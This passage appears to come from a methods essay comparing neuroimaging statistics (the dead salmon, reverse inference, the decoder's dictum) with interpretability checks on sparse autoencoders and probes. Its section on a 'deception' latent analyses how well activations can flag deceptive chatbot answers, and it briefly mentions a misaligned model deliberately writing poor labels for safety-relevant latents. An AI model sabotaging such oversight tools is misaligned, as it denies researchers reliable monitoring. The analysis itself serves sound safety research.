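Seven years later, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same check to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. For some copies they drew new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and for others they used the models' original weights from before training.

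They scored the latents with a common automatic procedure. A language model writes a label for a latent based on texts that activate it. The model is then given texts with certain words marked and predicts, from the label alone, whether those words activate the latent. A useless label gives an AUROC of about 0.5.

For the largest model, the scores from trained and random versions overlapped. For the smallest, they were further apart, which fits an earlier finding that the scores could be used to distinguish trained from random single-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues also included a control that gave every word a new random vector each time it occurred, and its scores stayed near chance.

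That control is the study's closest equivalent to the dead salmon, because its activations have no stable relation to the text. The latents of the random transformers scored well above it. A researcher who used only this control would have concluded that the scores detect learned features.

A random network's latents may be easy to label partly because of structure already in the text. Suppose an activation vector is a mixture of a few ingredients from a long list, *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is mostly zeros and *D* gives each ingredient a direction. A layer that multiplies *x* by a random matrix *W* produces *WDz*. This changes the directions but not *z*, so an SAE can still find the ingredients. Real layers aren't purely linear, and in toy experiments random ones seemed to make the data sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving sparsity or increasing it matters more.

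If a latent in a random transformer is active only on one word, the label "active on this word" is correct and predicts its behaviour well. The researchers measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different words. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in random models.

So trained and random models did differ, but the usual score didn't reflect the difference. Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models. They tested one family of models and sampled 100 latents per SAE. They also mention a study of chess-playing transformers in which SAEs found far more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest the results differ because a rare idea in language often comes with a rare word, while a useful idea in chess,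 such as a knight fork, needn't be rare on the board.

### A test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, since revised) groups these cases under the term "dead salmon", which it uses for an analysis that still returns an explanation when run on a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its opening example is deliberately easy. In a version of the language model BERT with random weights, many components of the activations correlate with the sentiment of 300 film reviews at p < 0.05, but these correlations are weak and an ordinary correction should remove them. In the harder cases, the effects are large compared with chance but small compared with those found in a random network.

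For those, the paper recommends a Monte Carlo test. The researcher computes a score for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, then repeats the whole analysis on *B* randomised networks and counts how many score at least as high. If *k* of them do, the p-value is

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

The added ones count the trained network as a member of the group. If training had made no difference, its score would be equally likely to hold any rank among the *B* + 1. With 20 random networks the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. At a threshold of 0.05, up to one random network in twenty would still pass, so the paper's claim that no dead salmon can survive this test if all weights are randomised is slightly too strong.

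The test also doesn't replace correction for multiple comparisons. If a researcher probes all 12 layers of BERT and uses Bonferroni correction, each layer needs a p-value below 0.0042. That is impossible with 100 random networks and requires at least 239. For 32,768 latents, it would require more than 650,000. Neuroimagers have a permutation method that needs far fewer. They record only the best score from each randomised analysis and compare the best real score with those. Twenty random networks could then be enough for any number of latents.

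The paper applies its test to three probing tasks, each time with 100 random networks.

| Property | Model and data | What was randomised | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | BERT, 1,000 film-review sentences | All weights | Every layer far better | No layer significantly better |
| Part of speech | BERT, 500 sentences | All weights | High accuracy, peaking in the middle layers | Only the middle layers better |
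| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160m, place names | All layers except the word embeddings | R² about 0.45 from the embeddings alone | Final layers better, by about 25 standard deviations |

The probe predicted 45% of the variation in the coordinates (an R² of 0.45) from the embeddings alone, which are the vectors that a model assigns to words or pieces of words before its first layer. That is about 100 standard deviations better than guessing, so most of what a probe finds deep inside the model could already have been in the embeddings. After the embeddings passed through random layers, R² fell to about 0.38.

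### Losing to a random network

It would be wrong to conclude that BERT has no information about sentiment. A probe's advantage over guessing has two parts:

(trained − guessing) = (random − guessing) + (trained − random).

The first part on the right is what the words and the architecture already make available. The second is what training adds, and the Monte Carlo test examines only this part. If the trained and random networks score equally, both may still contain plenty of information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about parts of speech. Many words almost always have the same part of speech, so a probe can often infer it from the word's identity, which survives a pass through random layers.

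The sentiment result is also weak evidence that training added nothing. BERT has 768 units per layer, so with ten-fold cross-validation a linear probe had to fit 768 weights to 900 sentences. Such a probe is noisy and could easily miss a moderate improvement. The advantage over random networks did grow towards the later layers, even though it never reached significance. And in GPT-2 and Pythia, different models admittedly, removing a single sentiment direction had cost most of the above-chance accuracy on film reviews. (Whether a probe has simply memorised the answers itself is a separate problem, for which language researchers developed control tasks.)

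The conclusions a researcher can draw depend on the choice of null model. The place-name experiment kept the trained embeddings and randomised everything after them. Because the embeddings are learned too, the experiment can't show whether the model learned geography at all, only whether the trained layers do better than random ones. The paper goes further and concludes that the model eventually encodes space beyond what the embeddings contain. But random layers damage the signal, so trained layers could beat them merely by preserving it. To support the stronger conclusion, the final layers would have to exceed the embeddings' score of 0.45, not just 0.38.

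The paper lists several other null models, including shuffled labels, partly trained networks and a random rotation of a layer's activations. The rotation is a poor null model for a linear probe because it preserves everything the probe can read. The probe should do equally well before and after the rotation, so comparing the two results can't test the probe. The rotation is a sensible null model for the claim that individual units have meanings, because it mixes the units together.

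### Knockoffs for latents

The first fault, too many uncorrected tests, has received less attention in interpretability. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addressed it with a statistical method called model-X knockoffs. From an SAE with 32,768 latents, trained on one layer of Pythia-70M, he kept the 512 that were most active on 4,096 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. He tested which of these were associated with positive or negative sentiment, while holding the false discovery rate at 0.1.

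For every latent, the method creates an artificial twin, the knockoff. The knockoffs have the same correlations with one another and with the other latents as the originals do, but they are constructed without looking at the sentiment labels. A regression then predicts sentiment from all 1,024 variables, and each latent's score is the size of its own weight minus the size of its knockoff's:

*W* = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its knockoff|.

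A latent that contributes nothing is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so the number of clear losses estimates how many clear wins are due to luck. The method picks the lowest threshold at which one plus the number of clear losses is at most 10% of the number of clear wins. Enkhbayar found 129 latents above the threshold, so at most 11 knockoffs can have beaten their latents by as large a margin.

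This improves on ranking latents by correlation, but the result is much narrower than the title suggests. It concerns association with labels and does not show whether the model uses these latents. The study also had no random network for comparison, so a latent in an untrained Pythia that responds to the word "awful" could have passed too. Preselecting latents by activity excluded more than 98% of the dictionary, including any rare latents for particular kinds of praise.

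The guarantee requires knowing how the latents are distributed. Enkhbayar approximated them with a normal distribution, although a typical latent is zero on most inputs and never negative. Even when the assumptions hold, the 10% is an average over many repetitions, not, as the paper suggests, an upper limit on the errors among these particular 129.

The other 383 latents, the roughly 75% that the paper rejected, are not necessarily noise, though the paper says they are. The method tests whether a latent adds information beyond all the others, so two latents that both track praise can make each other look unnecessary. The paper reports only one accuracy, 77.4%, measured on the same sentences used to fit the classifier.

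Lu, Fan and colleagues (2018) had already combined knockoffs with neural networks in *DeepPINK*, but they used them to select relevant inputs, such as columns in a data set, rather than anything inside the network. An ordinary network given the inputs and their knockoffs kept the error rate down in most of their simulations but often found few or none of the relevant inputs, so they designed a first layer in which each input competes directly with its knockoff.

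### Better methods or better statistics?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the proposed fixes for these failures are already statistical, such as limits on probe complexity, cross-validation for SAEs, and random baselines. This is its reply to researchers who would say that no statistical reform is needed because each failure belongs to a particular method and a better method will fix it. Researchers have introduced the statistical fixes one at a time, and the paper argues that recognising them as statistics would make it easier to apply them consistently and to see what they leave out.

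The reply is convincing for probes and SAEs but less so for saliency maps. Guided backpropagation fails because of how it discards negative gradients, and fixing that requires a different method, not a p-value. But many people found guided backpropagation visually persuasive, and it took a comparison with random networks to expose the failure, so its replacement must be tested the same way.

The paper calls passing such a test "a low bar". The larger problem it raises is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same trained network equally well, for instance when two pathways can each produce the behaviour alone. All of these explanations could beat every random network. Some tests also require much more compute than others. The paper points out that some null models need only one additional run of the network, which is true for a probe or an ablation. But a random-network test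 of an SAE requires training a new dictionary for each random network, and even 20 of those would take a lot of compute for a large model.

### Did the control come from the salmon?

Nothing in the papers suggests that interpretability took its null models from neuroimaging. Adebayo and colleagues say that their method derives from the statistical randomisation test, and they credit the idea of shuffling labels to a 2017 study of how networks memorise random data. None of their 43 references is a neuroimaging study. Heap and colleagues cite Adebayo's group for the null model. Their neuroscience citations concern the theory of sparse coding in the visual cortex, not statistics. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which compares SAEs with random baselines, cites Heap's group.

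The only paper that makes the connection to the salmon is the one named after it, which cites Bennett and Vul alongside Adebayo and Heap. It also traces random controls for probes to two language papers from 2018 and 2019. John Hewitt co-authored the 2019 paper two years before his paper with Ivanova and Zaslavsky on the lessons of neuroscience, so that collaboration can't have been the source of these controls.

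Random-network controls are therefore a rediscovery only in a loose sense. Like the salmon experiment, they run a complete analysis on a subject that can't have the property in question. But neuroimaging's remedy was to correct for multiple comparisons, and nobody proposed dead subjects as a routine control. Interpretability researchers developed their control from general statistics to address a different fault, and its memorable name came later from the salmon analogy.

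Correction for multiple comparisons has a different history. It came to interpretability late, from statistics, which had also supplied neuroimaging with its corrections. Enkhbayar mentions that neuroscience also has a problem with multiple comparisons, but he takes his remedy from work that statisticians published between 2015 and 2018. In 2025 he wrote that interpretability still lacked a principled way to deal with it.

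## Inferring a process from activity (reverse inference)

A latent can be a poor sign that a model is deceiving anyone even if it responds to deceptive texts in new data, and does so more strongly than anything in a random network. Its value as evidence depends on how often it is active when there is no deception and on how common deception is. Neuroscientists had the same problem when they inferred mental processes from brain scans, which they call reverse inference.

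### Broca's area and language

Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, complained of an "epidemic" of arguments with the same structure. Researchers find brain area Z active in their experiment, cite earlier experiments in which Z was active when people used mental process X, and conclude that their own participants were using X. In one study, people playing an economic game could punish cheats, and the researchers concluded from activity in the striatum that punishing was rewarding. A study on rats found more activity in the same structure during the suckling of pups than after cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding. Poldrack admitted that nearly every neuroimaging paper, including his own, explained unexpected activity in this way.

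As logic, the argument is invalid. Fire engines are red, but a red vehicle needn't be a fire engine. The conclusion would follow only if Z were active when X was under way and at no other time. Short of that, activity can raise one's confidence in X, and Poldrack used Bayes' rule to work out by how much:

P(X | Z) = P(Z | X) P(X) / [P(Z | X) P(X) + P(Z | not X) P(not X)].

P(X) is the prior, the probability that the person is using process X before anyone looks at the scan. It depends on the task. P(Z | X) is how often the area is active when the process is under way, and P(Z | not X) is how often it is active otherwise. The rule is easier to use with odds:

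odds of X after the scan = odds of X before the scan × P(Z | X) / P(Z | not X).

The last fraction, the Bayes factor, measures how selective the area is. If many different processes activate an area, its Bayes factor for any one of them is close to 1, even if that process activates it reliably.

Poldrack used Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe that textbooks associate with language, as an example. At the time, BrainMap, a database of imaging results, held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. He counted those that reported activity in a 20-millimetre cube in this region.

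| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 166 | 199 |
| Not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The cube in Broca's area was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19.1%) and in 199 of 2,353 others (8.46%), so the Bayes factor is 0.191 / 0.0846 ≈ 2.3. If the prior probability that language was involved is 50%, activity there raises it to 69%. By a common convention, this is weak evidence, because the Bayes factor is below 3. A factor from 3 to 10 is moderate evidence, and one above 10 is strong.

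Even 69% is too high for most reverse inferences, because researchers mostly make them when they did not design the task to engage the process, and the prior is then lower. With a prior of 10%, the same activity raises the probability to only 20%.

The Bayes factor also depends on the size of the region. It was 4.5 for a 4-millimetre cube and 1.7 for a 40-millimetre cube. The region researchers usually call Broca's area has about the volume of a 28-millimetre cube, so its Bayes factor is probably around 2. These figures are rough because BrainMap sorted experiments into broad categories, while a typical reverse inference concerns a narrower process.

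Outside the laboratory, people drew much bolder conclusions. Poldrack quotes 2007 claims about American politicians in the slides for a talk, *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*. Pictures of Fred Thompson increased activity in a frontal area "associated with empathy", and some people's insula was active when they saw John Edwards, supposedly a sign of disgust.

### Thousands of studies at once

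Poldrack advised researchers to be cautious when an area is unselective or its selectivity is unknown. He also suggested two ways to strengthen the inference. Researchers can look for more selective activity, perhaps in a smaller region or in several regions together, or they can use evidence other than brain activity to raise the prior probability that the process is engaged. In a study of moral dilemmas, for example, researchers inferred from brain activity that some dilemmas engage emotion more than others. They also found that people took longer to call it appropriate to push somebody off a bridge to save several others than to call it inappropriate, and they interpreted the delay as a sign of emotional conflict.

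A single experiment can't show how selective a brain area is. As *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* explains, the usual analysis compares a target condition with a control. This can show that a process activates an area, but gives no evidence about whether other processes activate it too. To measure selectivity, researchers need results from many kinds of experiment.

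Neurosynth, introduced in *Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data* (2011), was the most ambitious attempt to supply them. Poldrack was one of its developers. The software extracts words and brain coordinates from published papers and estimates which terms are associated with activity at each location. By 2015 it covered more than 11,000 studies.

Using a large database of studies did not prevent mistaken reverse inferences. In *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, Lieberman and Eisenberger used Neurosynth to argue that pain was the best psychological account of a region that is also active in studies of conflict, executive control and salience. Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, objected in *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain* (2015) that the argument rested largely on comparing pain with three other groups of terms,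 when the database contained more than 3,000 terms. He compared this to asking people whether they prefer green, fuchsia, orange or yellow, and then announcing that green is the only colour people like.

Lieberman and Eisenberger had also looked for the term with the highest z-score in the whole database at each of eight locations, and at six it was "pain". But a z-score measures how much evidence there is for an association, so it grows with the number of studies, which favors popular topics such as pain. When Yarkoni ranked the terms by the strength of their association instead, other words came first in most of the region. At one location the posterior probability was 86% for "experiencing", 82% for "pain" and 81% for "empathic", and an area can't be selective for all three.

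For *Pain in the ACC?*, Wager, Atlas and colleagues read the titles and abstracts of 240 studies that had reported activity near one of the supposedly pain-selective points. Only 12% of the studies were about pain, while half were about cognition.

Much of the gap between 82% and 12% probably comes from the prior, although the figures also concern different points, and one comes from counting words and the other from reading abstracts. Neurosynth calculates its percentages as if a term had an even chance before anyone saw the scan. With that prior, 82% corresponds to a Bayes factor of 4.6. If only 3% of all studies are about pain, the same Bayes factor gives 12%.

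*Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* (Rubin, Koyejo and colleagues, 2017) made the prior an explicit part of the calculation. Its statistical model was trained on 11,406 studies and learned 200 topics, each of which pairs a set of words with a location in the brain. A researcher can enter a description of the experiment along with the scan, because activity in the same frontal region may mean something different in a study of language than in a study of emotion regulation. Only about half of the topics were clearly interpretable, so a formal method doesn't guarantee that the categories make sense.

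### When reverse inference works

Hutzler (2014), in *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se*, defended a narrower form of the practice. If researchers hold the task fixed, an area may be much more selective for a process than it is on average across all scanner tasks. Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, a reply to the online version, accepted the analysis but said it didn't describe normal practice, because researchers rarely have earlier data from a very similar task and mostly use reverse inference when they don't know what to expect. He also pointed out that he had never called reverse inference wholly fallacious, although peer reviewers had begun to write of the "reverse inference fallacy".

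Poldrack was right about the practice, but Hutzler's defence has an implication that also matters for networks. An area's selectivity is a comparison of rates over some set of situations, so it can change when the set changes.

The certainty a researcher needs depends on what the inference is for. In *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, Calzavarini and Cevolani distinguish a weak form of reverse inference, which suggests hypotheses worth testing, from a strong form, which gives a reason to accept one. A Bayes factor of 2.3 may be enough to choose the next experiment, but it is far too low to conclude that a person was processing language.

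### A latent labelled "deception"

Suppose an SAE latent labelled "deception" becomes active while a chatbot answers a question, and a researcher concludes that the chatbot is deceiving the user. This is the reverse inference Poldrack described, with a latent in place of a brain area.

Assume that the latent is active on 90% of deceptive answers and on 2% of all others, and that one answer in 200 (0.5%) is deceptive. Out of 10,000 answers, 50 are then deceptive, and the latent is active on 45 of them. It is also active on 199 of the 9,950 other answers. The probability that an answer is deceptive, given that the latent is active, is

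45 / (45 + 199) ≈ 18%.

More than four in five alarms are false, even though this latent is far more selective than Broca's area. Its Bayes factor is 0.90 / 0.02 = 45, which counts as strong evidence under the usual convention. But deception is so rare in this example that false alarms on 2% of honest answers outnumber the correct alarms.

| Share of answers that are deceptive | Probability of deception when the latent is active |
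|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 5% | 70% |
| 0.5% | 18% |
| 0.05% | 2% |

A researcher who tests the latent on equal numbers of deceptive and honest answers could correctly report that 98% of the answers that activate it are deceptive. But anyone who inferred deception from its activation in ordinary conversations would be wrong most of the time.

To reach 90% when one answer in 200 is deceptive, the latent would have to be active on no more than 0.05% of honest answers. A researcher would need about 6,000 honest answers without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is that low.

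Combining latents can help, as Poldrack suggested for brain regions. If a second latent had the same rates and made its mistakes independently, the probability of deception when both were active would be 91%. But latents with similar labels probably make similar mistakes, and if both respond to crime fiction, the second adds little evidence of deception.

The weak form of the inference is still useful here. Someone who reads only the 244 answers that activate the latent will find 45 of the 50 deceptive ones and skip more than 97% of the reading. The other 199 of those answers are not deceptive, so it is a mistake to conclude that an answer is deceptive just because it activates the latent. An inactive latent is also informative, since it lowers the probability of deception from 0.5% to about 0.05%.

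### Labels written from the strongest examples

In practice, researchers have a label for a latent but not the two rates. The label is based on texts from a particular dataset, and these texts often leave out cases where the latent is only weakly active.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues looked at the sentences that most strongly activated a single BERT neuron and found an obvious theme. In another dataset, the same neuron's strongest examples also had an obvious theme, but a different one. Someone using only one of the datasets would have labelled the neuron with confidence. The researchers attributed the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the datasets, each of which contains only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. They recommended testing a proposed meaning on several datasets. A label that works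 within one kind of text may not hold across all kinds, which is the reverse of Hutzler's point.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They took each label to mean that the neuron is active on all and only the texts that refer to a certain concept. This is close to the condition under which Poldrack said reverse inference would be logically valid, and neurons shouldn't be expected to meet it perfectly. But even the labels that were given the highest confidence under the original method had high error rates. When the researchers intervened on the neurons, they found little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal role the labels suggested.

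SAE latents should support reverse inference better than single neurons do, just as a small cube in Broca's area supported it better than a large one. A larger dictionary divides the activations more finely, and a narrower latent is active in fewer unrelated contexts. Interpretability researchers can also train another dictionary to get more selective latents, an option neuroscientists don't have with brain regions. The evidence on the resulting labels is mixed, though. Only 17 of the 141 latents in the Boltz-1 study passed the odd-one-out test, and labels for random transformers can score as well as labels for trained ones.

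### What inactive examples add

Schulz and Fallows (2025), in *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent*, show how much a label depends on the examples used for comparison. In their method, a language model judges whether each word in a text fits a candidate label, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the label until the judgements match the latent's activity. They tested it on artificial features they had defined themselves, so they knew the correct labels.

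One of these features was active only on mammals, but the method labelled it "animal". Schulz and Fallows had given active and inactive words equal weight, but few of the inactive words were animals such as birds or frogs, so the wrong label incurred almost no penalty. After they added many more non-mammals, the method found "mamm", the beginning of "mammal".

Suppose a feature activates only on words for mammals, which make up 1% of a text, and 2% of the remaining words are for other animals. Using the label "animal" to predict activation gives the right answer for every active word and 98% of the inactive ones, which is a score of 99% if the two groups are weighted equally. Yet only about a third of the animal words in the text activate the feature. If words for other animals make up half of the inactive words in the test, the score drops to 75%.

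The label "animal" is too broad if the feature responds only to some animals, but this is harmless for reverse inference because the word is still an animal whenever the feature is active. A label that is too narrow is a bigger problem. If a feature responds to every mention of dishonesty and is labeled "the model is lying", the label may fit the strongest examples perfectly even though most of the activity has another cause. To detect this, researchers have to check active examples at all strengths, including weak ones.

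Inactive examples are also needed to calculate the two rates that make up the Bayes factor. In the calculation about deception, the latent was active on 199 honest answers and inactive on 9,751, which gives a false-alarm rate of 2%. It was active on 45 deceptive answers and inactive on five, which gives a hit rate of 90%. Bayes' rule also requires a prior, which has to come from somewhere else because it depends on how often models deceive in the setting where somebody will use the latent.

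Drawing inactive examples at random is a poor way to find misses. Only 5 of the 9,756 answers on which the latent is inactive are deceptive, so a random sample of 244 of them would usually contain none, and the latent would appear to activate on every deceptive answer. A better test is to take answers already known to be deceptive and count how many activate the latent.

The judge can also be at fault. Schulz and Fallows failed to label a feature that was active on palindromes, because their language model couldn't recognise palindromes even when given the right label. A judge that can't recognise subtle deception would likewise give a correct "deception" label a bad score. Schulz and Fallows mention a more worrying possibility, that a misaligned language model might deliberately write poor labels for latents that matter for safety. Their method still relies on a language model to judge labels,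 though not to propose them.

### Reading about deception and deceiving

Even a perfectly accurate label for a latent may not justify the conclusion that the model is carrying out the process the label names. Suppose a latent is active exactly when a text is about deception. It will be active when a chatbot summarises a fraud trial, explains how phishing works or continues a spy story, and the chatbot may be honest in every case. Because the label describes only the text, judging whether the model is deceiving the user also requires knowing how often the latent is active when the model is honest (the false-alarm rate) and how often the model deceives users (the prior).

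To estimate that second rate, researchers need deceptive answers identified without using the latent. Neuroscientists get something similar by choosing the task. A researcher can also instruct a model to lie, but then the latent may be responding to the instruction. Useful comparison cases would include honest answers to prompts that mention lying, much as the mammal test needed birds and frogs. Without them, a score for detecting deception may mostly measure how well the latent detects the topic of lying.

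Cho and colleagues trained probes to tell correct from incorrect answers, using a random direction as a control. This control can help show that the learned direction affects the error rate, but not that an active "incorrect" direction means the model is lying, because a model can repeat a common misconception without any deception.

Weiskopf (2021), in *What Decoding Can't Do*, separates two claims that decoding studies often conflate. The predictive claim is that the activity reliably indicates a mental process, as a symptom indicates a disease. The functional claim is that the activity is the mechanism that carries out the process. If someone uses a latent to flag conversations for review, only the predictive claim has to be true. Saying that a model deceives by means of this latent requires the functional claim, which no improvement in the hit rate or the false-alarm rate can establish.

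### Traces of Poldrack in interpretability

The warning did reach interpretability. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) cites Poldrack's paper to support the point that cognitive function is difficult to infer from neural recordings. Vilas and two of her three co-authors work at an institute for neuroscience, so the warning evidently came through that field.

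But Vilas and colleagues use very little of Poldrack's argument. They cite him in half a sentence while discussing a different problem, namely that finding a component with a causal effect does not explain what it does. As a remedy, they recommend explaining a system at several levels, from the task it solves down to its physical parts, an approach they trace to Marr and Poggio (1976). They come closest to Poldrack's calculation when they suggest that researchers ask how likely a method is to reveal that a hypothesised mechanism is absent, which is a question about false alarms. But they take this question from the philosopher Deborah Mayo's work on severe tests, not from reverse inference.

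The studies that write and score labels show no sign of Poldrack's influence. Schulz and Fallows list 11 references, all on machine learning, and neither the Boltz-1 study nor Heap and colleagues cite him. An obvious source for their tests with inactive examples is standard machine learning training, which teaches people to count a classifier's false alarms and misses. Neuroimaging and interpretability again seem to have drawn on the same statistics separately.

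Interpretability researchers can estimate the Bayes factor much better than Poldrack could. He had to rely on what 749 papers reported, whereas they can run a model on a million texts and record every activation. The prior is harder to estimate, and common scores leave it out by design. An AUROC does not depend on the proportion of positive examples in a test, and a test with equal numbers of active and inactive examples fixes that proportion at half. A label can therefore have an excellent score even if nobody has checked how often the labelled process occurs. In neuroimaging, Wager's group had to read 240 abstracts to find out how often such processes occurred.

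## Information that can be decoded but is not used

Brain decoders and probes can show that information is present in a system, but not that the rest of the system uses it. For example, suppose someone trained a classifier to identify doctors from the handwriting on their prescriptions. Its success would be no evidence that pharmacists pay attention to handwriting, since they only need to know the drug and the dose.

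In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) gave the name "decoder's dictum" to the assumption that being able to decode information from a pattern of brain activity is strong evidence about what the pattern represents. They argue that the dictum is false, although many neuroscientists accept it. *Canonical template tracking*, for example, presents above-chance decoding as evidence about the content of brain representations.

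### Decoding from the retina

Nobody thinks that the retina recognises faces. But everything a person sees passes through it, so a sufficiently powerful decoder could tell from retinal activity whether the person is looking at a face. Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina", and Ivanova and colleagues explain it with a theorem called the data-processing inequality. If an object affects the visual cortex only through the retina, then

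I(object; cortex) ≤ I(object; retina),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Later stages can lose information or put it into a more convenient form, but they can't add any.

The same holds for a neural network in which each layer receives only the output of the previous one. If a probe can decode a property of a text from layer 10, a powerful enough probe could also decode it from layer 1 or from the text itself. A probe's success on layer 10 is therefore no evidence that layer 10 computed the property.

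Many neuroscientists respond by allowing only linear decoders, which predict from a weighted sum of the activity. A downstream brain area could plausibly compute such a sum, so a linear decoder's success suggests that the information is in a usable form, though the area may not use it. A linear decoder can also miss information that the system does use because, as Ivanova and colleagues point out, real neurons and most network layers also compute nonlinear functions.

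Researchers can get better evidence of whether decodable information is used by comparing decoding with behaviour. Suppose people sort photos into animals and objects as fast as they can. If a brain area supplies the information for their decision, the photos that are hardest to decode from its activity should also be the ones people sort slowly or wrongly. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), Grootswagers and colleagues found in 2018 that the category of an image was decodable across broad parts of the visual system, but that only some of these representations predicted how people categorised it. Even such a link is only a correlation, because a blurred photo could be hard to decode from an area and hard for people to sort even if the area plays no part in the decision.

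### Reaction times and the decoder that was always wrong

A decoder can also succeed without using the property it is supposed to decode. Suppose half the participants in a study find task A harder than task B and respond more slowly on it, while the other half find B harder. On average, reaction times don't differ between the tasks, and neither does brain activity that only reflects effort. But if the researcher trains a separate decoder for each person, each decoder can use effort to distinguish the tasks. This can raise accuracy whichever task the person finds harder, so averaging accuracy across people doesn't cancel the confound.

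Todd and colleagues warned in 2013 that familiar ways of controlling confounds may fail with pattern decoding. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with made-up numbers. An experiment has four runs, each with one trial of condition A and one of condition B. The signal depends only on trial order, and is 10 in the first trial of each run and 20 in the second. To balance the order, A comes first in two runs and B in the other two.

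| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition A | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Condition B | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

The two conditions have equal averages, so a t-test correctly finds no difference between them. But a classifier trained on three runs and tested on the fourth has an accuracy of 0%. When run 1 is left out, A averages 16.7 and B averages 13.3 in the other runs, so the classifier learns that A has the higher signal. In run 1 the signal is 10 for A and 20 for B, so both predictions are wrong. The same happens whichever run is left out.

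A researcher puzzled by this result might check the reaction times. If people took 100 milliseconds in first trials and 200 in second ones, the usual t-test would again find no difference between A and B, and the researcher would wrongly dismiss reaction time as an explanation. Görgen and colleagues propose analysing the reaction times exactly like the brain data, with the same classifier and division into runs. The accuracy is then also 0%, which points to the cause. They recommend running the same analysis on variables of the experimental design, such as trial order, and on simulated data that contain no effect.

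Brain researchers still run controls of this kind. *Hierarchical Representation of Multistep Tasks in Multiple-Demand and Default Mode Networks* reports that cross-validated differences in reaction time explained no additional variation when added to the model of the brain patterns, and that the main findings held. *Decision processes underlying effort avoidance and their relationship with metacognition* also reports that the brain's representations of reward and difficulty remained significant after a correction for reaction time.

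The equivalent for a sentiment probe would be to train the same classifier on only the length of each film review. If negative reviews tend to be longer and length alone gives 65% accuracy, a probe that reaches 70% is only five percentage points better than this baseline.

### Random labels for words

Language researchers started from a different suspicion, that a probe might learn the task on its own. For example, a probe that can identify a word can often memorise its part of speech, even if the language model does not represent grammar.

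Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this memorisation directly. They gave every distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always be a preposition, for example. The language model can't have learned these labels, so a probe can only predict them by recognising words and memorising their labels. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as

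selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels.

They tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real labels and 21.6 points more accurate on the meaningless ones. Dropout, the most common method for keeping such probes simple, didn't reliably help, but reducing the hidden layer to 10 units did, while barely reducing accuracy on the real labels.

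In a control task, each word must keep the same random label wherever it occurs. If every occurrence had its own random label, no probe could beat chance on new text, and all probes would look highly selective. Barez and colleagues omit this condition when they describe control tasks as random labels assigned to inputs.

Selectivity can change how researchers compare layers. A linear probe's accuracy was 97.2% on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second and 96.3% on an untrained network that received the same word vectors. The second layer barely beat the untrained network on accuracy, but it had the highest selectivity, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are harder to identify from the second layer, so the probe has to rely more on what the layer encodes about grammar.

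### Problems with the control labels

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues agreed that probes need controls but objected to the control task. It gives a word the same label in every sentence, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. The best solution to the control task is therefore a lookup table, which is a poor model of a real language task.

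*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. Its method, which gets answers by prompting the language model, scored 74.48% on the control labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although another test had indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that activations contain nothing about random labels, so any accuracy on those labels must come from the probe. But activations identify words, which is enough to look up their labels.

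*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaced accuracy with the length of the message needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message must include a description of the probe. A probe that memorises thousands of words needs a long description, so the measure penalises memorisation and the probe does not have to be tuned for selectivity.

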